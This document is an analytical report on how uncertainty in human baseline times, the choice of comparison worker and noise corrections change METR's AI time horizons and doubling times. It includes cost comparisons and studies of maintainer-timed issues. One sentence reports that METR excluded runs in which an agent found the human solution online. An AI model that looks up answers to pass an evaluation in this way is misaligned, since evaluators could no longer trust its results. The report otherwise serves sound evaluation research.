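Here θ is a task's difficulty for AI, t is the human time, and a and b are constants found from tasks with known times, such as METR's. Once a and b are known, the formula can be turned round to predict the human time of a new task from its difficulty:

t = e^((θ − a)/b)

For example, suppose 15-minute tasks have a difficulty of 0 and four-hour tasks a difficulty of 2. Four hours is 16 times as long as 15 minutes, so each additional point of difficulty multiplies the human time by 4. A new task with a difficulty of 1 should take a person about an hour.

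*BRIDGE* applies this to SWE-bench and to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and finds that the predictions agree well with the available human annotations and with expectations about the tasks. For SWE-bench, agreement with the annotations doesn't establish that the predictions match actual working time. METR's contractors took about eight times as long as the assigned length on the easy issues they tried, so a prediction close to one of these figures would be far from the other. Only timed attempts can show whether the method predicts the annotated length or the working time.

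The straight line is also unreliable in parts of the range. Difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so AI results can't reliably tell them apart, whatever formula converts difficulty into time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relationship should stay roughly linear beyond 30 hours, about the length of the longest tasks in TH1.1. If it is flat or unusually steep there, a method calibrated on shorter tasks would assign the wrong lengths to week-long ones.

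Outside software, the relationship between human time and AI success can be weak throughout. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of only a weak correlation on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. If human time doesn't predict AI success on a set of tasks, AI success can't be used to estimate how long those tasks take people.

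Using predicted times to measure AI progress can also become circular. If developers train their next models intensively on database work, those models will solve more database tasks, so the tasks' estimated difficulty will fall and the formula will predict that people need less time for them. A task could go from four hours to one hour even though no person had become faster. The models would then be recorded as solving one-hour tasks, which would hide part of their progress. Calculating the difficulties once, from a fixed set of older models, would prevent these changes. It would not help with tasks that all the older models failed, since there would be no way to tell from their results which of those tasks is harder.

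All these methods would benefit if METR timed people on some of the long tasks. If the errors in its estimates vary about as much as those on the four easy SWE-bench issues, successful attempts at ten randomly chosen tasks would establish the average error to within roughly a factor of two. At 40 hours per attempt and one success in five, that would take about 2,000 hours and cost $100,000 to $200,000 before bonuses. The tasks would have to be chosen at random because those that are easiest to find people for are probably also the easiest to estimate.

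## How far do these choices move time horizons and growth rates?

Human performance enters the formula for the time horizon mainly through the task length t, regardless of whom METR times or how it treats failed attempts. The effect of an error in t depends on whether the error is the same for short and long tasks.

### An error that is the same for every task

If METR had timed slower people, who needed k times as long on every task, each t in the formula would become kt. A horizon of kh would then give the same predicted success rates as before, because

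log(kh) − log(kt) = log h − log t

Every fitted horizon would therefore be k times as long, with the same slope β.

METR calculates the growth rate from a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = A + d/D

Here d is a model's release date, D is the doubling time and A is a constant. Multiplying every horizon by k adds log₂ k to A and leaves D unchanged. The line moves up without getting steeper, so it reaches any given horizon earlier by

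D · log₂ k

| If every task really takes | Shift in doublings | At a doubling time of 3.6 months | At a doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times its rating | 1.2 | 4.3 months earlier | 8.4 months earlier |
| 10 times its rating | 3.3 | 12 months earlier | 23 months earlier |

The factor of 2.3 is roughly the spread between people who do the same task. METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is seven months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. If people are faster than the ratings imply, each date moves later by the same amount.

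Even a tenfold error moves a forecast by only one or two years. Kwa and colleagues note that if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, their original trend would still predict that within a decade AI agents could do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The doubling time often affects forecasts more than an error in every task length does. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, 3.8 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. Those dates are about 13 months apart, while getting every task length wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move them by four to eight months.

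These dates also assume that the doubling time stays constant. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the results from METR's January suite about equally well but give very different forecasts. If growth is speeding up, a given error in task lengths moves later milestones by less, because each doubling takes less time.

Changing whose hours count moves the dates because the milestone stays at 167 hours, but it doesn't make any AI system more capable. The date for a specific project stays the same because its length changes too. If contractors would take 100 hours to rebuild a certain program and slower workers would take 230, using the slower workers' times makes both the project and every AI horizon 2.3 times as long.

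### An error that changes with task length

If the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones, or smaller, the growth rate changes too. A simple way to describe such an error is

t = c · r^m

where r is METR's rating, t is the time the right workers would need, and c and m are constants. When m is 1, every rating is off by the same factor c. When m is below 1, the ratings exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks, and when m is above 1 they understate it. A horizon of h on METR's scale becomes c · h^m on the correct one, so each measured doubling is really m doublings, and the true doubling time is D/m.

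For example, suppose tasks rated at one hour really take an hour, but tasks rated at 16 hours take eight. The ratings span four doublings and the true lengths span three, so m is 3/4. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8 months. Ratings that exaggerate the spread of task lengths in this way may explain much of the unusually fast growth on SWE-bench Verified.

We can't detect an error of this form from AI results. If we replace the ratings with the true lengths and divide the slope β by m, METR's formula predicts exactly the same success rates. We can only tell which version is right with more accurate measurements of human times.

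The size of the effect depends on how many doublings the trend covers. The table below compares two spans, assuming that the ratings are correct at the short end and gradually become wrong by a factor of 2.3 at the long end:

| Change in the best horizon | Doublings | Measured doubling time | If the longest tasks really take 2.3 times their rating | If they take their rating divided by 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
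| From 2 seconds (GPT-2) to 110 minutes (o3) | 11.7 | 207 days | 188 days | 231 days |
| From 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) to 40 hours | 3 | 3.6 months | 2.6 months | 6.0 months |

In the first row, both alternatives fall within the 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues give for the trend since 2019. In the second row, the same error produces doubling times that differ by more than a factor of two. METR's long-run growth rate is therefore fairly robust to errors in the human times. The growth rate over the past year is much less robust, because it covers only a few doublings and depends on tasks whose lengths METR mostly estimated.

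### A scale with three kinds of timing

METR's scale combines staff times for tasks of a few seconds, contractor times for most tasks up to eight hours, and mainly estimates for longer tasks. If the estimates were all 1.5 times too long and the other lengths were correct, the error would not affect measured growth while the best models' horizons were below eight hours, or once they were well above. In between, the measured horizon would gain an extra 0.58 doublings, or about two months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

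This extra gain would be hard to spot on METR's plot. METR fits one curve to each model's results on the whole suite, so a six-hour horizon already depends partly on the model's results on longer tasks. The gain would be spread over several models and could look like a period of faster progress.

METR has tested the boundary between staff and contractor times by leaving out the one-step SWAA tasks, which its staff did. Kwa and colleagues found that without these tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than the overall trend since 2019, and they consider the two trends close enough to agree. METR's March note on its modelling assumptions reports that dropping SWAA changes horizons by less than 10%. The upper boundary has no similar test, because removing the tasks with estimated times would leave almost no tasks above eight hours.

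The contractor times may also include time spent reading instructions and submitting answers, which would inflate short tasks by a larger percentage than long ones. If this overhead were three minutes on every task, removing it would reduce Claude 3 Opus's horizon from six minutes to about three, but GPT-5's only from 137 minutes to 134. The gap between them would grow from 4.5 doublings to 5.5, and the doubling time would be about 18% shorter.

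Using maintainers' times for work on real codebases could have a larger effect. If maintainers are 12 times as fast as contractors on jobs of every length, the doubling time stays the same and AI reaches every milestone 3.6 doubling times later. But if contractors are slower only because they spend 80 minutes learning the code on each job, jobs that take them 100 and 560 minutes take a maintainer 20 and 480. The longer job is then 2.5 doublings above the shorter one in contractor time and 4.6 in maintainer time, so the same AI results that give a doubling time of 131 days on the contractor scale would give about 71 days on the maintainer scale.

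The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a more extreme example, using an "intersection-based" horizon, the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's human baselines, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It would be only 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The estimated date for AI reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026. When two curves fall at similar rates, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way, so this kind of horizon is far more sensitive to the human data than METR's horizon is.

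### A reanalysis with uncertain human times

In a reanalysis published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler considered a range of plausible lengths for each task to see how much the resulting time horizons and doubling times vary. AI wrote practically all the code, which ErnestScribbler has made public.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or less than two weeks for a doubling time of 131 days.

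Including uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because they were already wide, mainly owing to the limited number of tasks. Since independent errors combine by their squares, a 14% increase on a logarithmic scale means that the uncertainty from the human times alone is a little over half as wide as the uncertainty METR already included. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same increase would widen METR's interval from 5.3–66 hours to roughly 4.4–79 hours.

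A systematic error as large as the spread between people multiplies or divides every horizon by 2.3. The rule for a constant error applies here, with k = 2.3 or its inverse, so the doubling time doesn't change. This is a fairly demanding test, because METR's whole pool would have to be 2.3 times faster or slower than the right workers.

Counting failed attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%. Models would then reach each milestone 1.3 to 2 months earlier if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 2.5 to 3.9 months earlier if they double every seven months. If the strongest models gained 47% and the weakest 28%, the total growth between them would increase by only 0.2 doublings. These results suggest that leaving out failures has a modest effect on METR's suite, although in theory it could severely compress the long end of the scale.

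ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, and says that this bias could change the doubling time. If the people who did eight-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who did one-hour tasks, the slower group would need 12 hours for the longer tasks. A rise in the horizon from one hour to eight on METR's scale would then be a rise from one hour to 12 at the slower group's speed. That would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to about 110, a 16% change, which is larger than any that ErnestScribbler found.

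An analyst could measure such a bias with records of who attempted which task. The analyst could model the logarithm of each working time as the sum of terms for the task's length, the person's usual speed and chance, and estimate all the task lengths and speeds together. People who did both short and long tasks would make it possible to compare those who did only one or the other. HCAST baseliners averaged only about four attempts each, and many of those attempts failed, so estimates of individual speeds would be poor. But the analyst only needs to know how the average speed of people who did long tasks compares with that of people who did short ones, and could estimate this much more accurately.

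### METR's own checks

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any one model. If the suite's one-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, which moves all the points in the same direction and has less effect on the slope. The same is true of many errors in the human times, since METR uses the same task lengths for every model. Changing how they weighted the tasks or fitted the trend made little difference to the slope. The doubling time was 207 days at 50% reliability and 204 days at 80%.

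One way to test how much the choice of workers matters is to rate every task by its fastest successful baseliner, then by its slowest. If times are log-normal with the spread from METR's March note, the fastest of four people typically takes the average time divided by about 2.2, and the slowest takes about 2.2 times the average. If every task had four successes, switching from the fastest to the slowest would change all the horizons by the same factor, so the doubling time would stay the same. But a long task may have only one success, so its fastest and slowest times are the same. In that case, rating by the fastest person would shorten the one-hour tasks but not the long ones, which would make AI progress look faster. Rating by the slowest would make it look slower.

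In its March note, METR also measured random error in the task lengths. It compared people who succeeded on the same task and found that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the task's true length. It also checked estimates made before baseliners succeeded on a task, and about 80% of these are within a factor of four.

An estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 2.2 for a single timed success and 1.5 for the average of four. METR could only check estimates for tasks that someone finished, so the estimates may be less accurate for tasks that nobody finished. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that METR's dataset lists at 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version, so at least one of these lengths must be wrong.

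The horizons of the best models depend on only a few long tasks. Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite that METR used for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If METR had estimated the lengths of all 19 with independent errors of the usual size, the average length would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3. Any error shared by all the estimates would be in addition to this.

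### How random error raises the newest horizons

Random errors in task length flatten the curves that METR fits. A strong model succeeds on some tasks whose lengths are overestimated, so it seems to do well on very long work. It also fails on some tasks whose lengths are underestimated, so it seems unreliable on short work. The flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of models near the top of the scale and lowers most models' 80% horizons.

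METR estimated the size of this effect in two ways. First, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Shortening tasks would reduce horizons somewhat even if the original ratings were correct, so the drop doesn't prove that those ratings were too long.

The second method is called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). METR added random errors of different sizes to the task lengths, creating 200 altered datasets for each size, and recalculated the horizons. It then fitted a curve showing how the horizon rises with the amount of noise and extended it backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

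SIMEX lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

The correction is very uncertain because it extends the curve into a range with no data. When METR added about as much noise as the task lengths already contain, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon stayed the same in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. METR thinks correcting for noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

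The correction mainly affects the newest models, so it would slow recent growth. Without it, the time horizon rises by 2.4 doublings from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If the correction leaves GPT-5's horizon unchanged and lowers Claude Opus 4.6's to 7 hours 38 minutes, the rise is only 1.7 doublings, and the doubling time between the two models is 37% longer. The effect is smaller on a trend that includes many earlier models, so this result is compatible with ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times change by less than 10%.

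Correcting for noise lowers the newest horizons, while counting failed attempts raises them. If the two corrections are independent, a 30% reduction followed by an increase of 28–47% would leave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher than before. Older models' horizons would only increase. The 12-hour figure could therefore be about right while the recent growth rate is too high.

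The choice of tasks can matter as much as errors in their lengths. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks.

### Why doublings are not all equal

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, not every doubling of the horizon would be an equal gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how human time relates to difficulty for AI. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that never falls, and used the same curve for all systems. They also gave each task its own difficulty.

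To test whether the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes was real, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curved version was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, a time horizon would take a little over two years to grow from 2 to 30 minutes, the same as from 2 to 30 hours, although the first change requires only a small improvement. Nguyen and Fithian compared a system with a four-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found that their success rates differed much less than for other jumps in horizon, whatever the length of the task.

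Horizons in the flat range are also hard to measure. If success rates barely change between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in the results can move the 50% point a long way. Some of the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian recalculated in this range fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, their horizons are almost the same as those from a straight line.

The flat range therefore has little effect on current horizons, but it makes growth rates sensitive to the starting point. GPT-4, for instance, has a horizon of about four minutes. If its horizon were really eight minutes, every later system's lead over it would shrink by one doubling. Claude Opus 4.6's lead would fall from 7.5 doublings, on METR's figures, to 6.5, and the doubling time calculated between the two models would be about 15% longer.

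Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their model doesn't use release dates. They also measured each system's ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled this measure to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible, it matched them almost exactly, and more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. A straight line still gives a good measure of overall ability because the flat range covers only part of the scale and METR's formula uses a system's results on every task.

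METR's steady doublings may therefore be better evidence of a steady rise in ability than of a steady rise in the length of task that AI can complete. Equal steps on this ability scale also may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that no existing measure of AI capability provides one.

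## Which human is the AI being compared with?

The claim that an AI system can do an eight-hour task means different things depending on whose time is measured. Suppose a freelancer new to a large codebase needs eight hours to make a change to it. If newcomers lose a fixed 80 minutes finding their way around, a maintainer would need 6 hours 40 minutes. If newcomers instead take 12 times as long on every job, the maintainer would need only 40 minutes. The claim describes a more capable system if the eight hours are the maintainer's, because the freelancer would then need 9 hours 20 minutes under the first assumption and 96 hours, more than two working weeks, under the second.

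When the AI is compared with a domain expert, the task's length also depends on what the expert already knows. A task that takes a specialist in MD5 attacks eight hours could take weeks for a good security engineer from another area.

METR's published horizons are closest to the freelancer's version. On its results page, METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The first is that the figure reflects what a new hire or remote contractor can do in eight hours, which is less than an experienced professional does in a normal working day. The second is that the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third is that they are "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and results that a program can't score. Timing different workers would address only the first reason.

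### Choosing the worker to suit the question

A company deciding whether to send a self-contained job to a freelancer or an AI agent should measure the job's length by the freelancer's working time. Both start from a written brief and know nothing else about the project, and the company pays for the time the freelancer spends reading. METR's figures suit this question best, provided its contractors resemble the people the company would hire. For a specialised job, the company would hire a specialist, who may be faster than METR's contractors.

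If the company wants to know whether AI could replace a member of staff, using the freelancer's time would overstate the AI's ability. New employees are slow at first, but they speed up as they learn the codebase. An agent that starts every job with no record of earlier ones stays at the level of a newcomer. The experienced employee's time is therefore the right standard, and the tasks should come from that employee's work.

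OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a skilled researcher as the comparison. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify whether this researcher already knows the project. In an established codebase, someone who does could get much more done in a few days than someone who doesn't.

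Tracking progress over time depends less on which kind of worker is chosen than on using the same kind throughout. Outside contractors are practical for this because METR can hire similar people again and give them any task. Maintainers are harder to standardise because each codebase has its own maintainers, whose speed depends on how long they have worked on it.

The workers should also have the same tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* rates its tasks by how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help, whereas METR let people use language models on RE-Bench. People with AI help finish sooner, so the task lengths are shorter and the AI horizons lower.

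In METR's pilot study, a newer model cut the time people needed from eight hours to 4.4, which suggests how large this effect can be. If METR timed people again each year with the latest models, an eight-hour task could become a 4.4-hour task. A new model would then have to improve considerably just to keep the same horizon.

### What the same fix costs

The choice of worker also changes how cheap an AI system must be to compete. On the first of METR's internal issues, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, and both produced a fully acceptable fix. At METR's rate of $143.61 an hour, the maintainer's fix costs about $12 and the contractor's about $194.

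The contractors METR hired earned $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, so the contractor's fix would cost $68 to $135. A contractor would have to work for less than $9 an hour to match the maintainer's $12.

An AI agent's work also needs review. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, which costs $8.38 at the same rate. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one good fix is

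(c + 8.38) / p

The contractor's fix needs a review as well, which brings its cost to about $202. If the maintainer's own fix needs no review, the most that an agent can cost per attempt is:

| Agent's success rate | To beat the maintainer | To beat the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.59 | $194 |
| 80% | $1.20 | $153 |
| 50% | Impossible, even if free | $93 |

Below a success rate of 70%, using the agent costs more than having the maintainer do the work, even if the agent is free to run, because reviewing its failures costs more than the fix. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. In practice, AI models fail some tasks every time, and retrying those tasks would only increase the cost.

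Adding the cost of learning the codebase would not close the gap. A working month of learning costs about $24,000 at the same rate. Spread over 1,000 later jobs, that would add about $24 to each and bring the cost of this fix to $36.

On longer jobs, the maintainer and a contractor may be closer in cost. The maintainer's work on the first part of issue 9 cost $562. If a contractor needed only the usual 80 minutes more, the same work would cost $754, about a third more.

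### Why dividing by ten doesn't work

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so dividing published horizons by about ten might seem to convert them into maintainer hours. That would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, and the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra to four hours.

The 5–18x ratio comes from issues in METR's own codebase, where a newcomer had to learn how the code worked. METR designed the tasks in its test suite not to require this. The 56-minute data-conversion task, for example, has no maintainer, so nobody has years of experience with it. To finish it in under six minutes, someone would have to be ten times as fast at this kind of programming. Some people would be faster than METR's contractors, but the ratio doesn't measure how much faster.

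Even for work in real codebases, it is doubtful that a single divisor fits jobs of every length. All the ratios come from jobs that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, and the gap may be much smaller on longer jobs.

Dividing by ten also lowers the apparent ability of some models more than others. Given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a model with a 30-minute horizon would look almost as capable as before, but one with a five-hour horizon would look much weaker.

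A better approach is to give AI systems tasks that maintainers have done and see how often they succeed.

### Issues timed by maintainers

METR did this in August 2025 with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average.

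Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue in a basic agent set-up. METR installed the necessary software beforehand and checked that the issues didn't depend on private discussions. It then ran tests that the agent had not seen, which the original developers had written for their own solutions. METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 57%. On METR's main suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Using that horizon and a slope of 1 in METR's formula, we can compare the result with what different conversions predict for an issue of average length:

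| How maintainer time converts to contractor time | Contractor's time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1 hour 18 minutes | 43% |
| 80 minutes extra | 2 hours 38 minutes | 28% |
| Ten times as long | 13 hours | 7% |

The result fits either of the first two, but a tenfold conversion predicts far too few successes. This is a rough test, with only 18 issues, all from well-documented projects, but it is direct evidence against dividing by ten for jobs of this length.

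METR also concluded that the core programming in these issues was no harder for the model than HCAST tasks of about an hour. In a footnote, it adds that one might even expect the issues to be easier, because contractor times probably overestimate how long work takes. This seems backwards. If contractors are slow, a task that takes them an hour contains less work than an issue that takes a maintainer an hour. The maintainer's issue should therefore be harder, which makes the 38% success rate slightly more impressive than METR implies.

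### What maintainers could merge

METR then manually reviewed one solution for each of 15 issues to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but METR found none of them fit to merge.

All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to maintain. METR also judged that one had wrong or incomplete core functionality, even though it had passed.

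In one stdlib-js issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji and other characters that consist of several parts. Its function passed all 26 tests and worked like the human version, but it was longer, repeated unnecessary checks and didn't use the library's own function for counting such characters. The agent's work on tests, documentation and formatting was also inadequate. METR estimated that someone would need 15 minutes to make the agent's work mergeable.

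METR estimated that the solutions that had passed needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, and that all 15 solutions needed an average of 42 minutes. The first figure is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the issues took maintainers. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they came from its own reviewers rather than the projects' maintainers.

Four passing solutions are also a very small sample. If half of all passing solutions were mergeable, all four would still fail review about one time in 16. But METR's later finding that maintainers would reject many AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues supports the same conclusion.

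Both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards. The same code might be good enough for a small internal tool, and an agent given more specific instructions about tests and documentation might have done better.

### Why AI slowed down experienced developers

METR took the 18 issues from its trial of experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own repositories with and without AI. In that trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed the developers down. This seemed to conflict with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, because many of the developers' tasks took about an hour, and an assistant that can complete half of such tasks would presumably save time.

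Judging by the agent's success rate, the August study suggests that quality standards explain more of the conflict than familiarity does. When the issues are rated by maintainer time, without conversion, the agent is predicted to pass the tests on 43% of them, and it passed on 38%. Either familiarity or chance could account for the difference of five percentage points. On the 15 issues that METR reviewed, the success rate fell from 27% to zero when the standard was merging rather than passing the tests.

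Familiarity probably matters more for the time AI could save. If a maintainer needs 78 minutes alone and 42 minutes to repair the agent's solution, the agent saves time only if writing instructions, waiting and reading the result take less than 36 minutes in total. For a newcomer who would need 158 minutes alone, the limit is 116 minutes, assuming they can repair the code as quickly as the maintainer. The same agent could therefore slow down a maintainer and still help a newcomer.

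The two explanations also overlap, because knowing a project includes knowing the standards its code must meet. A contractor might write a working function but overlook the documentation rules or an existing function that a maintainer would have reused. If newcomers attempted the same 18 issues under the same review, the results would show how much of the quality problem they share with AI agents.

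METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which more recent models appeared to speed developers up considerably. Developers still benefited from knowing their code, but the models had improved enough to help them anyway. The earlier slowdown is therefore evidence about early-2025 tools and shouldn't be taken as a lasting gap between time horizons and real work.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in the follow-up's raw data. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk working without it. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and doesn't affect the others, a developer who leaves out those five will appear to gain nothing.

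Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same hour, recording an hour for each makes the work appear to take three times as long as it did. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

The pilot with a fixed research task avoids part of the selection problem, because every participant gets an AI model and only the model differs. It measures how much more a person can do with the newer model, in this case about 1.8 times as much. But nobody in the pilot works without AI, so the result can't be converted into a time horizon based on unaided human work.

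### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish their agents' success rates on the companies' own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Assuming a slope of 1, their 50% horizon is about two and a half hours, far shorter than the working week that METR's November update suggests for the strongest models.

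Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's horizons. He estimates that horizons at 80% reliability derived from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

For the METR side of this comparison, Naam uses estimates rather than direct measurements. They convert models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. Comparing at 80% also makes the result sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the agent lacks access to a system. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even an otherwise perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to his argument.

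Using the hours of experienced staff, who know their company's code, could explain part of the gap. But the kind of work also matters a great deal. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. So neither a factor of 33 nor a factor of ten can be used to convert contractor hours to staff hours.

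### Witkin's case against the human baselines

Witkin thinks METR should compare AI with engineers who have expertise in the task. He cites the HCAST researchers' remark that people at work mostly attempt tasks they and their employers expect them to complete. In his example, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes completes a task that takes a typical baseliner five hours. He argues that if an engineer with more relevant expertise needs only one hour, the five-hour figure is misleading about how well the model can substitute for engineers.

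That objection is fair when the question is whether AI can replace such an engineer. It matters less to a company that has no such engineer and would have to hire a generalist. Witkin is also right that METR's public summaries were too broad when they described the times simply as those of "humans".

He goes further and takes the 5–18x ratio as near-certain proof that METR's times are inflated, possibly by a lot, and as a rough measure of how much faster relevant expertise makes people. But METR's maintainers had also worked on the code before, which an outside expert would not have done, so we can't use the ratio to estimate how much faster experts would be on HCAST tasks.

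Witkin's example also shows how much the growth rate could change if, as he expects, specialists save the most time on long tasks. If specialists needed an hour for one-hour tasks but only a fifth of the rated time for eight-hour tasks, the eight-hour tasks would take them 96 minutes. The three doublings between one and eight hours would shrink to about 0.7 of a doubling, and a measured doubling time of 131 days in that range would become about 580 days.

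No one has shown that specialists have such a large advantage. Witkin also expects the confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data and included that uncertainty, the intervals for AI horizons changed little. The reanalysis can't show how fast people METR never hired would have been.

One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some information, so the useful question is how much it should change people's views. The reader suggested that Witkin predict how much faster a different group with different incentives would be, then ask METR or another research group to test the prediction. They could do so by paying specialists a fixed fee per task and timing them on a few one-hour and eight-hour tasks. If Witkin is right, the test would also take less time than METR's ratings suggest.

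Another reader accepted much of the criticism but thought the exact hours hardly matter, because the graph mainly shows that progress is roughly exponential. This defence works only if the errors don't change much with task length, which Witkin disputes.

### Comparing AI with the baseliners' success rate

METR's horizon depends on how long people take to complete tasks but not on how often they succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI systems' reliability with that of the human baseliners. The resulting intersection-based horizon is the task length at which the AI and human success curves cross.

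The argument for this is that people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's fitted curve for its baseliners implies that they would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, or 7% if a month means 167 working hours. The post's author sees no reason to require a 50% success rate before calling an AI system human-level on tasks of that length.

On this measure, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, although its ordinary 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's horizons over the same period.

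A short formula shows why this horizon is so sensitive to the human data. If a is the logarithm of the odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much it falls each time the task length doubles, the AI and human curves cross at a task length of t minutes, where

log₂ t = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the numerator is about 0.76. Its success rate falls almost as slowly as the baseliners' (b is 0.40 for the model and 0.38 for the baseliners), so the denominator is only 0.02. The curves therefore cross about 38 doublings above one minute, which gives the horizon of 444 billion minutes. The post's author warns against taking this figure literally.

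The author then assumes that better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, with no change on one-minute tasks. This would make their b about 0.25 and raise the denominator to about 0.15. The curves would then cross after 5.2 doublings, so Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes.

The underlying success rates differ much less than these two horizons do:

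| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's baseliners | Hypothetical stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 87% | 78% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

On one-hour tasks, the model and the stronger, hypothetical group are almost equally reliable. On 16-hour tasks, the model is more reliable than the people METR timed but less reliable than the hypothetical group. METR could find out how realistic that group is by paying people enough to keep working on long tasks.
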